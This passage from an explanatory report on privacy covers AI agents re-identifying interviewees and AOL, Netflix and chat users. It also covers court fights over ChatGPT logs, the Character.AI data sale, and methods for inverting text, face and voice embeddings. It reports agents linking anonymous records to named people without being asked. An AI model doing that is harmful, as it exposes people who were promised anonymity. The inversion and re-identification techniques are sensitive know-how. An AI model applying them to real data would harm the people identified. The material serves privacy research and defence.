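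The transcript that Li rejected shows how such a record can become identifying later. The project it describes was probably still under review, so there was no paper to find. The search turned up earlier work with similar methods and some of the same authors. Li expects that the transcript can be matched to the paper once it comes out, and the same goes for transcripts from other scientists in the collection who described unfinished work.

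Lermen and colleagues later credited their agent with identifying 9 of the 33 scientists they tried. Their 27% success rate is close to Li's 25%, but the two teams chose their transcripts differently. As a share of all 125 scientists, the rates are 7% for Lermen and 5% for Li. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran another agent on the same interviews and confirmed six identifications. They can't tell whether these are the same six scientists Li identified, because neither team published names.

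All of these numbers depend on checking by hand. A checker can see whether a paper fits a transcript, but not whether someone the search missed would fit better. Lermen and colleagues caught two wrong names only because the transcripts contradicted them. Sweeney had an independent party confirm her 35 hospital matches, but nobody did that for the interviews because only Anthropic or the scientists themselves could.

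*AgentDoxx*, whose authors include Li, replaced some of the hand-checking with repeated runs. It ran its agent four times on all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least two of them with high confidence. That left 43 people, or 3.4%. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

Li told Anthropic about the findings the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It also clarified what the data's description said about consent, but the transcripts stayed online.

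The participants' consent is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic published private material, but it doesn't show what they expected. In the general workforce interviews, the AI interviewer assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists expressed doubts about their own technical skills or criticised their colleagues, and others described uses of AI that a journal or employer might not allow. Someone might agree to publish such remarks only because their name isn't on them.

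### Old files and new agents

Ko and colleagues also used the two files that made re-identification famous. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the Netflix data and asked an agent to find one person's record among them from a few of that person's ratings. Half of the star ratings were off by one, and the dates were off by up to three weeks. The agent could write and run code, but it had only general instructions, not the formula that Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed for this task.

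With two ratings, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. The fairer comparison is probably with the 60.2% that the classical method reached when it allowed dates to be off by three weeks instead of two. With eight ratings, both were right about 99% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right only 53.3% of the time with two ratings, and its results varied a lot between samples. The advantage over the classical method was therefore limited to one model in the hardest setting.

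The pool was also small. Picking one record out of 1,000 takes 10 bits of information, while picking one out of the full Netflix file takes 19. The experiment is stronger evidence that attackers no longer need to design a special program than that agents would outperform one on the full file.

The AOL test is more striking because the searches were already about twenty years old. Ko and colleagues excluded users who had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves, then chose 40 long histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It used sources such as professional directories and archived web pages, which can still show the address and employer a person had at the time. The 40 were promising cases, so the one-in-four result is a poor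 estimate for AOL users in general, and the researchers again confirmed the matches by hand.

Agents may also link records when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small invented tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, with exactly one person in both. They asked agents for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70 to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of data, and GPT-5 in 0 to 25%. Adding an instruction to protect privacy lowered the averages to 7% and zero respectively, but the agents then completed somewhat fewer of the ordinary tasks. A company that asks an agent to study its old anonymous logs could therefore get names in the answer without looking for them.

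### What removing names leaves

The usual way to make text safe to share is to mask names, addresses and similar details. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT conversations, kept the 30 that touched on private matters, and replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. An agent that read all 30 together identified one person by combining the rough location, research topic, job and timing of events with public career histories. The researchers could confirm that the name was correct because the conversations came from at most 12 users in their own circle.

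The agent identified just one person, but among these tests on real conversations, this is the only result that somebody could check against a list of the possible users. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the person down to a broad group. Ko and colleagues think chats may reveal more than searches because the assistant asks questions. Someone who searches for "knee pain" reveals little, but a chatbot will ask how the injury happened, and the answer may include the sport, the place and the date.

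*AgentDoxx* measures the limits of masking on a larger scale. The study covered 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum under their own identity. It collected facts from web pages they had linked to, and a model used those facts to write an invented interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers therefore know who each interview is about. Thirty readers who tried to tell the invented interviews from Anthropic's real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

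The researchers removed people's names and other direct identifiers before running any attack. The best five of their 15 model setups still named the right person in 47 to 48% of interviews. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28% of the people from memory, without searching the web.

They then tried stronger protection on 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had solved.

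| Treatment of the interview | Share of its characters changed | Average success of 12 model setups |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model removes the identifying phrases | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| False details replace some of the true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

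After ordinary masking, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people. Masking software looks for certain kinds of words, such as city names. It would find nothing to mask in this invented example, "I ran the harbour excavation for six years before I started teaching", although very few people could have said it. False details worked better, but they make the record untrue, and several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

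The researchers also left the interviews unchanged and told the models to protect privacy, which cut the average success rate to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld a name, the person's real name was already in its search results, so anyone who keeps a record of those results still has the name.

These rates probably overstate the risk for ordinary people. Everyone in the collection had a public presence and had chosen to talk about it, and the facts in the interviews came from web pages that a search could find. On average the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors, because a professor's university and research topic usually point to one person, while dozens of actors appear in the same film. The bus driver with a rare illness and no web page might be safer from such an agent than a little-known academic, but that could change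 if a newspaper writes about her.

Mistakes also harm people, because they can attach one person's remarks to another person's name. When the right person was in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

### Twenty million chats as evidence

If masking leaves chats partly identifiable, it matters who gets them. *The New York Times*, whose reporters had identified AOL user 4417749, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. A federal court in New York now handles that case together with similar ones from other newspapers and from authors. In US lawsuits each side must give the other relevant evidence, and the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how the service uses their work.

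OpenAI was deleting some of those logs in the ordinary course of business. On May 13, magistrate judge Ona Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Those users weren't parties to the case. OpenAI fought the order and reports in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since restored users' control over their chats.

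OpenAI and the plaintiffs next disputed which chats the company had to hand over. According to OpenAI, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million, a number OpenAI had itself proposed, as National Law Review (2026) reported. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and in December she refused to reconsider. She also extended the order to the authors' class action, over objections that OpenAI (2025) raised in a court filing.

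On privacy, OpenAI argued that tens of millions of the conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and that the *Times* wanted to search them on the chance of finding someone who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall. The news organisations answered that OpenAI would remove identifying information first and that a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it, would cover the rest. Wang agreed with the news organisations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported her view that OpenAI hadn't shown how its users' privacy was at risk with both protections in place.

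On January 5, 2026, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's orders. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards behind the decision as the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order. The sample is a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds. The logs are also relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, because that defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. Stein accepted that Wang had "adequately balanced" the users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

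A district judge who reviews an order like this one asks whether the magistrate judge made a clear error or misapplied the law. Stein found neither, which is narrower than finding that nobody could re-identify the chats. He also ruled before Li finished the paper on Anthropic's interviews and before the studies by Lermen, Ko and their colleagues, which followed in February and March. AOL's file had long since shown that people can be found through what they type, but evidence that software could do it cheaply was just appearing.

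OpenAI has since complied. It says its de-identification is "intended to remove or mask" personal and other private information, and that tight access controls keep the *Times* from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant to the case. Given the experiments with masked text, the access controls look like the more important protection. A lawyer who can only read chats under supervision can't easily give them to a web-searching agent, the way someone with a leaked copy could.

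No study shows how many of the 20 million chats a determined attacker could trace to a named person. Many chats contain nothing personal. The risk also depends on whether an attacker can tell which chats come from the same user, as AOL's user numbers allowed. If not, the attacker has to identify each person from one conversation, while the agent in Ko's experiment could combine clues from several.

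The day after Stein's ruling, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the plaintiffs also wanted sanctions against OpenAI and the recovery of possibly millions of deleted chats. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI says that both Wang and the *Times* pointed to Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another lawsuit, but it denies that this sets a precedent.

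### Character.AI's users in bankruptcy

In a lawsuit, the other side usually receives data temporarily and under a judge's supervision, but in a bankruptcy the new holder keeps it. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it was seeking to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets, free of other people's claims as far as the law allows.

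Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a press release of November 24 from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, one of the state attorneys general who opposed the sale. The sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. It would include chat histories, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The release also quotes Character.AI's privacy policy, which told users that the company doesn't sell personal information.

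Nobody had disguised these chats, and each one is linked to its user's profile. A user who signed up under a nickname might feel anonymous, but the new owner receives the nickname, the IP addresses and everything the user ever told a character. If the user once mentioned a school and an illness, the owner would be in a better position to identify them than any of the researchers above, who had only the text.

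The 48-page contract form that Character.AI offered to bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested on the use of the data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A company called Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million contract on November 16. The deal depended on a court order that would let the chats be transferred without asking users for consent again, and the privacy promises ended at closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The judge could still include duties to users in the order that approves the sale. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*), so users had no record to judge it by.

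Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Character.AI denies that this was a sale to a data buyer, which answers the worry that a data broker would get the chats. Adult users who want to keep their accounts may well prefer a sale to a shutdown. The company also says the buyer is committed to keeping its privacy standards. That commitment doesn't restore the promise in the old privacy policy, and the statement offers adults no way to keep their chats out of the transfer.

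The company did agree to exclude accounts it knows belong to under-18s from the sale. California counted accounts registered to minors, so the chats of a child who gave a false birth date may be sold along with the adults' chats. The statement also includes no promise to delete the minors' chats, which would stay with a bankrupt company that no longer has a platform.

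## Reading an embedding when the encoder is known

Many vector databases keep the original text beside each vector, but some hold only the vectors, so a thief who copies one of those gets rows of decimals. What the thief can learn from them depends mostly on having the encoder that produced them. The thief can usually get it, because developers tend to choose popular encoders that anyone can download or pay to use. Even when the encoder is secret, an outsider can sometimes work out which one a search system uses from the documents it returns, as Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) showed in *Embedding Inference Attack*.

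Someone who has both the vector and the encoder can check a guess about what the text was, infer facts about it such as its topic, or try to reconstruct it.

### Checking a guess

An encoder φ gives the same text the same vector, or list of numbers, every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. So someone who holds a stored vector e and suspects that the text x̂ produced it can compute φ(x̂) to check. If φ(x̂) and e have a cosine similarity of 1, the guess was right. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, assume that two different texts so rarely share a vector that an attacker can ignore the possibility. There are a few predictable exceptions. An encoder that ignores capital letters gives "Bus" and "bus" the same vector, and one that reads only the first few hundred words gives the same vector to two reports that differ only on the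 last page.

Suppose somebody holds the bus driver's vector but not her message. There are far too many possible 77-character messages to try them all. Two years later, she posts the same question, word for word, in a patients' forum where she uses her real name. The holder encodes the forum's posts, compares them with the stored vectors, and finds one pair with a similarity of 1. This links her name to the vector and to anything stored beside it, such as the date or an account number. It works even if the chatbot company deleted the message and kept only the vector. The holder doesn't need to reconstruct the message, and checking one post against ten million vectors is an ordinary search for a vector database.

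The wording has to be the same, though. If the driver rephrases her question for the forum, the similarity will be high but below 1, and that could also be true of another driver's question. In an example by Morris and colleagues, a guess with the wrong birthday and birthplace scored 0.99, as did a guess that lacked only a comma.

### Inferring facts about the text

Someone with no candidate text can still try to infer what kind of text produced the vector. The simplest way is to encode short descriptions, such as "a question about a nerve disease" and "a question about income tax", and see which result is closer to the stored vector. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports that such inferences can work for tweets and medical records even when the vectors come from an unfamiliar encoder.

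If the attacker has some examples with known answers, they can instead train a small classifier on the vectors. The classifier can predict attributes that the text doesn't mention. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) trained one to identify a sentence's author. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, it distinguished between hundreds of authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style. Only some types of encoder gave such good results, though nobody had designed them to record authorship.

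Hospitals might pass vectors to people who aren't allowed to read the notes behind them, for example to monitor a system that writes summaries. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors reveal the race recorded in a patient's file. They gave a language model hospital notes without the race field and saved two vectors for each note: the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and the average of its states over all the tokens. They then adjusted the model so that a classifier using the last-token vector could predict race hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common groups. With the average vector, the classifier still did substantially better than that. Testing one kind of vector therefore doesn't show that another vector of the same note is safe.

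Rare attributes are harder to infer reliably. Suppose 1 in 1,000 stored questions is about stiff-person syndrome, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 questions, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so about 8% of the flagged questions would be about the disease. The classifier is too inaccurate to diagnose anyone, but it narrows 100,000 vectors to about 1,100, which an attacker can then examine by slower methods.

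### Why the text might be in the numbers

Each of the 1,536 numbers from OpenAI's smaller encoder takes 32 bits in the usual format, so a vector has room for 49,152 bits. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits to specify one of them, and 32 tokens take about 530 bits. English is predictable, so a good compressor would need fewer. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turn this into a limit on the number of tokens L that a vector can hold:

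L ≤ (d × b) / log₂ |V|

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits per entry, and |V| is the vocabulary size. For OpenAI's vector the limit is nearly 3,000 tokens, or several pages of text.

This shows that a vector has enough room for a sentence, but the encoder may not store one there. An encoder that returned the same 1,536 numbers for every input would have the same capacity and reveal nothing. Real encoders learn to place related texts close together, which doesn't obviously require them to preserve the name of a town. Kuratov and colleagues stored long texts in single vectors without using an encoder. For each text, they adjusted a vector until a language model could reproduce the text from it. Their largest model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of them correct. They put the limit for existing compression methods at about ten tokens per vector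 without losing any text.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the capacity argument. It proves that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost certainly produce different vectors at the last token, so in principle the vector determines the whole text. The proof doesn't cover every encoder, and rounding the numbers, as databases often do to save space, can give two texts the same vector.

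Even then, an attacker has to find the text. Websites store passwords as hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the password. In practice every password has its own hash, and anyone can check a guess against it, but a guess that is one letter off gives a completely different hash, so the attacker learns only that the guess was wrong. An embedding helps an attacker much more, because a guess that is nearly right gives a vector that is nearly right. Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient method that is certain to recover a prompt from its last vector alone, but attackers can make a lot of progress by improving guesses that come close.

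### Reconstructing a sentence by correcting guesses

The earliest attacks recovered words but not their order. Song and Raghunathan got back 50 to 70% of the words in a sentence. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues report in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) that these methods also couldn't handle repeated words and mostly found common ones that carry little meaning. A later method wrote whole sentences, and Tragoudaras and colleagues confirmed that these resembled the originals. But when Morris and colleagues tried it on 32-token passages, it reproduced none of them exactly.

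Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, uses two language models. To prepare, the attacker collects millions of ordinary texts and uses the encoder to compute a vector for each. Morris and colleagues put the cost of encoding 5 million passages with OpenAI's encoder at $35 in 2023.

The first model, the inverter, learns from these pairs to write a text from a vector. Its first guess is usually on the right subject but wrong in the details. In the main test, that guess was exactly right at most 1% of the time.

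The attacker then encodes the guess as a vector ê. The second model, the corrector, receives ê, the stored vector e, the difference e − ê, and the words of the guess. It has learned from the inverter's mistakes which changes of wording go with which differences between vectors, and it uses this to write a better guess. The attacker encodes the new guess and repeats the process.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954.

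| Round | What the guess got wrong | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birthday, birth year and birthplace; calls him just "an artist" | 0.85 |
| 2 | Birthday and birthplace | 0.99 |
| 3 | One missing comma | 0.99 |
| 4 | Nothing | 1.00 |

The attacker can stop when the similarity reaches 1. If it never does, the attacker needs another stopping rule. Morris and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds. In their most thorough search, they also kept several guesses at each round, had the corrector revise each one in several ways, and continued with the results closest to the stored vector.

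This method depends on access to the encoder. After 50 rounds without the more thorough search, vec2text had reconstructed 52% of the texts exactly, while a version that corrected its guesses without encoding them recovered only 4.2%. When Morris and colleagues started from random tokens instead of the inverter's guess, vec2text did almost as well, so most of the information must have come from the vector.

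In the best-known result, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages, which were like those in its training data, from embeddings made with GTR-base, a free encoder. For the OpenAI encoder of the time, it recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages and 8.0% of those with about 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* got nearly the same results for GTR-base and for the longer passages, but couldn't check the 60.9% because the inversion model used for it isn't public. The public inversion model, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token ones. An attacker therefore needs an inversion model trained on texts of roughly the same length as the target texts.

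Morris and colleagues also tested vec2text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. The real names had been removed from the notes, and other researchers had filled the gaps with invented ones. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Its errors can be plausible. In one note it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson", which could point an investigator to another person.

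Vectors can also preserve strings with little meaning. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* reports a test on leaked passwords, 1,000 at each of three difficulty levels. The vec2text method recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones from the vectors of OpenAI's older encoder. The corresponding model for GTR-base recovered none.

### What current commercial encoders give away

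Elaasar and Lopes attacked the health prompts with a retrained vec2text. They trained it for newer encoders from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and for GTR-base. They also tested it on four other types of text, again with 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters each. The paraphrases are the general instructions reworded by a language model. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces.

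| Type of text | OpenAI (1,536 numbers) | Mistral (1,024) | GTR-base (768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

OpenAI's encoder leaked the most in every row, but this doesn't show that longer vectors leak more. The encoders also differ in their training, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't test the same encoder at several lengths. Reconstructions of all the prose were close to the originals in meaning, even when the words differed. The code reconstructions were much further off.

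The GTR-base column may be the most instructive, because Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% with the same encoder, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 6 to 15%. The two studies used different texts, and Elaasar and Lopes searched less thoroughly. They allowed at most five rounds of correction, stopped as soon as the similarity no longer rose, and followed only one guess at a time. In the 2023 experiments, following several guesses had more than doubled the number of exact matches. Elaasar and Lopes had also trained their models on passages of up to 128 tokens, while the test texts had perhaps 15 to 20. An attacker who searched more thoroughly and had better-matched training data would probably do better than the table shows.

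The table's rankings are also tentative, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once and a second run might give different ones. They did not test the attack with the wrong vector, which would have shown how much of its success came from knowing how people usually phrase health questions. The attack recovered 47.4% of health prompts exactly, including any names in them, but such general questions rarely contain names. The evidence that counts recovered names separately is still the clinical test by Morris and colleagues, which used notes about hospital patients and an older encoder.

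An attacker may be able to fill in a missing name by checking guesses. Suppose vec2text gets the driver's sentence right except for the town and the illness. Trying every combination from lists of 5,000 towns and 7,000 rare diseases would take 35 million guesses of about 20 tokens each, which would cost $70 at the 2023 price quoted by Morris and colleagues. The right pair would score 1. If the score also rises noticeably when only the town is right, the attacker can find the town first and then the illness, with 12,000 guesses. Elaasar and Lopes didn't try this. The method works only if the rest of the sentence is right and the missing word is on the attacker's list, so "Harnwick" would be easier to find than an unusual nickname.

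Most of the work in the attack is preparation. Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took Elaasar and Lopes about 62 hours on a machine with five graphics processors. An attacker can then reuse the models on any short text embedded with that encoder, whoever wrote it. Adding random noise to the stored vectors makes reconstruction harder, but a company has to do that before the vectors leak.

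### Longer texts

Most of these results are for texts of a sentence or two. The drop from 60.9% to 8.0% in the 2023 tests suggests that exact words are much harder to recover from a single vector for a longer text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack on emails from the energy company Enron. A language model proposed texts, and the attack kept those whose vectors were closest to the original email's. The reconstructions often revealed important information from an email even though they shared only some of its words.

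Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, have gone furthest with single vectors of long texts, though they aimed to help people explore medical research, not to attack anyone. They trained a language model on the vectors of about 190,000 summaries of clinical trials, then had it reconstruct unseen summaries, averaging 304 tokens, from their vectors. When the researchers encoded these reconstructions again, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the published version of vec2text and 0.77 for vec2text after further training on such summaries. This score measures closeness of meaning, so a reconstruction could score well even if it gave the wrong number of patients. For a record about a person, a reconstruction like this might reveal the diagnosis and treatment but get the dates wrong.

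Many systems cut long documents into passages and store a vector for each, which helps the attacker. When Ondov and colleagues gave vec2text a separate vector for each section of a summary, its score rose to 0.82 without further training.

Some search systems store about a thousand vectors for every page, one for each small square of its image. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to draw a page from its vectors alone. When they tested it on pages it hadn't seen, text-recognition software could read 47% of the original words in the drawings, and 45% of the numbers, acronyms and capitalised words, which include most names. When the researchers used a drawing as a search query, the original page came first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. For a second encoder that figure was 70.2%, and the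 drawings contained fewer of the right words than the most similar training page did. So the attack may recover a page well enough to identify it without making its text readable.

Shuffling the thousand vectors cut the share of recovered words to about 8%, but each vector still carried traces of its place on the page. A model that put the vectors back in order raised the share of pages that came first in the search from 3.8% to 93.5%.

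A language model also computes internal vectors for every token it reads, and a service may save these to avoid computing them again. They are much easier to reverse than one vector for a whole text. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can recover the text one token at a time. For GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that means at most about 50,000 guesses per position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports a search that recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, taking about 27 seconds per token. In a direct comparison, an earlier method by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 prompts correctly at 0.65 seconds per token.

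### Faces and voices

An attacker needs the same words to check a guess about a text, but may need only another clear photo of a person to check whether a face vector came from them. Engineers train face encoders for this kind of matching, so that two photos of one person get similar vectors, whatever the lighting or haircut, and photos of different people get dissimilar ones.

Suppose a shop in the driver's town has a camera that stores a vector for each face and the time of each visit, but no names or photos. Two years later the local newspaper prints the driver's photo with its report on her fundraising walk. The shop runs the photo through its encoder and finds the closest vectors, which gives it a list of her visits, possibly including some from before she was ill. This kind of match is much harder for her to avoid than an exact match on a question, which she could rephrase.

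The American company Clearview AI does this with billions of photos it has copied from websites and social networks, computing a vector for each face in them. A police officer uploads a photo, and the system returns the pictures with the closest vectors and links to the pages they came from, which may give the person's name. Someone who can't be identified this way today may become identifiable when a friend posts a photo of them with their name and the company adds it to the collection.

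Vectors from different encoders can't be compared directly, so Clearview couldn't use the shop's list as it stands. But the shop has the right encoder, and so would a company that bought the whole system. Morris and colleagues also cite research showing that faces can be reconstructed from their vectors, so a thief might rebuild a face and submit the picture to another service. A match would depend on how closely the rebuilt face resembled the real one.

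A larger collection also produces more false matches. Suppose two different people's vectors match by mistake once in a million comparisons. If the shop has 50,000 vectors of other people, a search for the driver will turn up 0.05 false matches on average. If a chain has 10 million, the search will turn up ten. The chain would then need other facts, such as the town or the time of a visit, to tell which matches are hers.

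Voice embeddings carry much the same risk. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) uses a publicly available encoder that turns each stretch of speech into 192 numbers. A call centre that stored only these numbers could later compare them with those from a podcast in which the caller gives her name. The researchers also trained classifiers to estimate a speaker's gender, age, accent and profession from the numbers, so the stored numbers may help narrow down who the caller was even before a named recording turns up.

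Hospitals hold embeddings of the body that were computed for purposes other than recognising people. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tests whether the vectors from five brain-scan encoders can link scans of the same person, and what else they reveal. Using only the vectors, a classifier inferred the patient's sex with 68 to 95% accuracy, depending on the encoder and the collection of scans, where guessing would give 50%. The encoders that made scans easiest to link were not always the ones that revealed sex most clearly. A hospital that chose an encoder because its vectors were hard to match could therefore still reveal other facts about its patients.

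## Old embeddings and newer tools

In 2023, a company that deleted its texts and kept only the embeddings had three protections against a thief recovering the texts. The thief had to train an inversion model for that company's encoder. If the encoder was secret, the thief couldn't do this. The company could also add a little random noise to every vector, which stopped vec2text and hardly affected search. Researchers have since found ways around all three protections, and their methods also work on vectors copied years ago.

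### Inversion without training for each encoder

Few attackers would spend days training vec2text for a handful of vectors from an obscure encoder. ZSinvert, which *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* used on the Enron emails, does not need this training.

The attacker gives an ordinary language model the open-ended instruction "tell me a story" and takes the 30 tokens it rates most likely to come first. For each of these beginnings, the model suggests 30 next tokens, making 900 candidates. The attacker encodes them all, keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the stored embedding, and repeats this until the text is long enough. The attacker then runs the search again, this time telling the model to write a sentence similar to the first result, so that its suggestions fit the subject better.

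The search often recovers the meaning of a text but not its exact words, so a second language model corrects the wording. The researchers trained this model on 400 documents, each paired with five attempted reconstructions. Its only input is the attempts, not the stored vector or the encoder, so an attacker can train it once and use it with any encoder, including one that doesn't exist yet. Training took ten minutes on one graphics processor and used reconstructions from a single encoder, Contriever, but the model also improved reconstructions from three other encoders. For GTR, it raised the average F1, which measures how many words two texts share in any order, from 32 to 54 out of 100.

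Even so, the results are closer to paraphrases than to copies. One passage reported that patients could lose a lot of weight with one type of stomach surgery and not need a second operation, and the reconstruction contained all of that in different words. For the openings of the Enron emails, GPT-4 judged that 82 to 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the encoder, leaked some information about the original. A reconstruction can pass this test by getting only the topic right, but some kept more detail. One included the name of the county in the email, the printing the writer was doing, and the hope of making money from a picture.

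ZSinvert takes less computation than vec2text to set up but more for each text. With the researchers' settings, nine rounds of search on a 32-token text take roughly 260,000 encodings, which would cost about 40 cents at OpenAI's 2023 price. After about twenty texts, the attacker would have made as many encodings as vec2text needs for training. ZSinvert therefore suits an attacker who wants to read a few particular vectors, but vec2text is still better for reading a whole database.

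### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

ZSinvert still requires access to the encoder, which an attacker may lack if a company keeps its encoder private or the provider has withdrawn the one that produced an old vector. If a search system still uses the encoder, the method of Raelijohn and colleagues may identify it with queries as simple as random letters, but only if the encoder is on the attacker's list of candidates.

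Different encoders give unrelated numbers for the same text, so a vector is hard to interpret without its encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* found an average cosine similarity of about zero between the vectors that two encoders, GTR and Granite, computed from the same passages. But the distances between texts should be similar under both encoders, because they depend on what the texts mean. The bus driver's question should be close to other questions about muscle disease and far from questions about income tax with either encoder.

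The same study uses this to translate vectors from one encoder's format into another's. Its method, vec2vec, starts with a pile of vectors from an unknown encoder. The attacker also chooses an available encoder and runs it on texts of a similar kind, none of which need to be among the hidden ones. The translator is a chain of three small networks:

F(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

The adapter A₁ maps a vector u from the unknown encoder into a shared space, T processes it there, and the adapter B₂ converts the result into the known encoder's format. Two more adapters allow translation in the other direction.

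The attacker has no text whose vector is known in both formats, so there are no right answers to train on. One substitute is an adversarial loss, in which a separate network learns to tell translated vectors from real ones and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. By itself, this only makes the translated vectors look right as a group, so the translator could still turn a question about muscles into a realistic vector for a question about tax. Two other goals prevent this. Cycle consistency requires that translating a vector and then translating it back returns nearly the same vector. The other goal requires pairs of vectors to keep their similarities, so if two stored vectors have a similarity of 0.8, their translations should too. A simpler goal requires that converting a vector into the shared space and back to its own format preserves it. When the researchers removed either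 cycle consistency or the preserved similarities, the translator did no better than chance.

Researchers trained translators between five encoders, using 1 million vectors from each, computed from passages in a Wikipedia-based collection. They then translated vectors of new passages and compared each one with the known encoder's own vectors for 8,192 passages. The closest was the vector for the same passage in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the known encoder's own vectors for the same passages.

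Three of the five encoders are built on the same language model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. A company that adapts a popular encoder and keeps the result secret may therefore have little protection. Vectors from encoders of different families almost never matched until they were translated. The translator also converted vectors from a 2023 encoder into the format of a much larger one from 2025, and 92% of them were closest to the right vector among 1,024.

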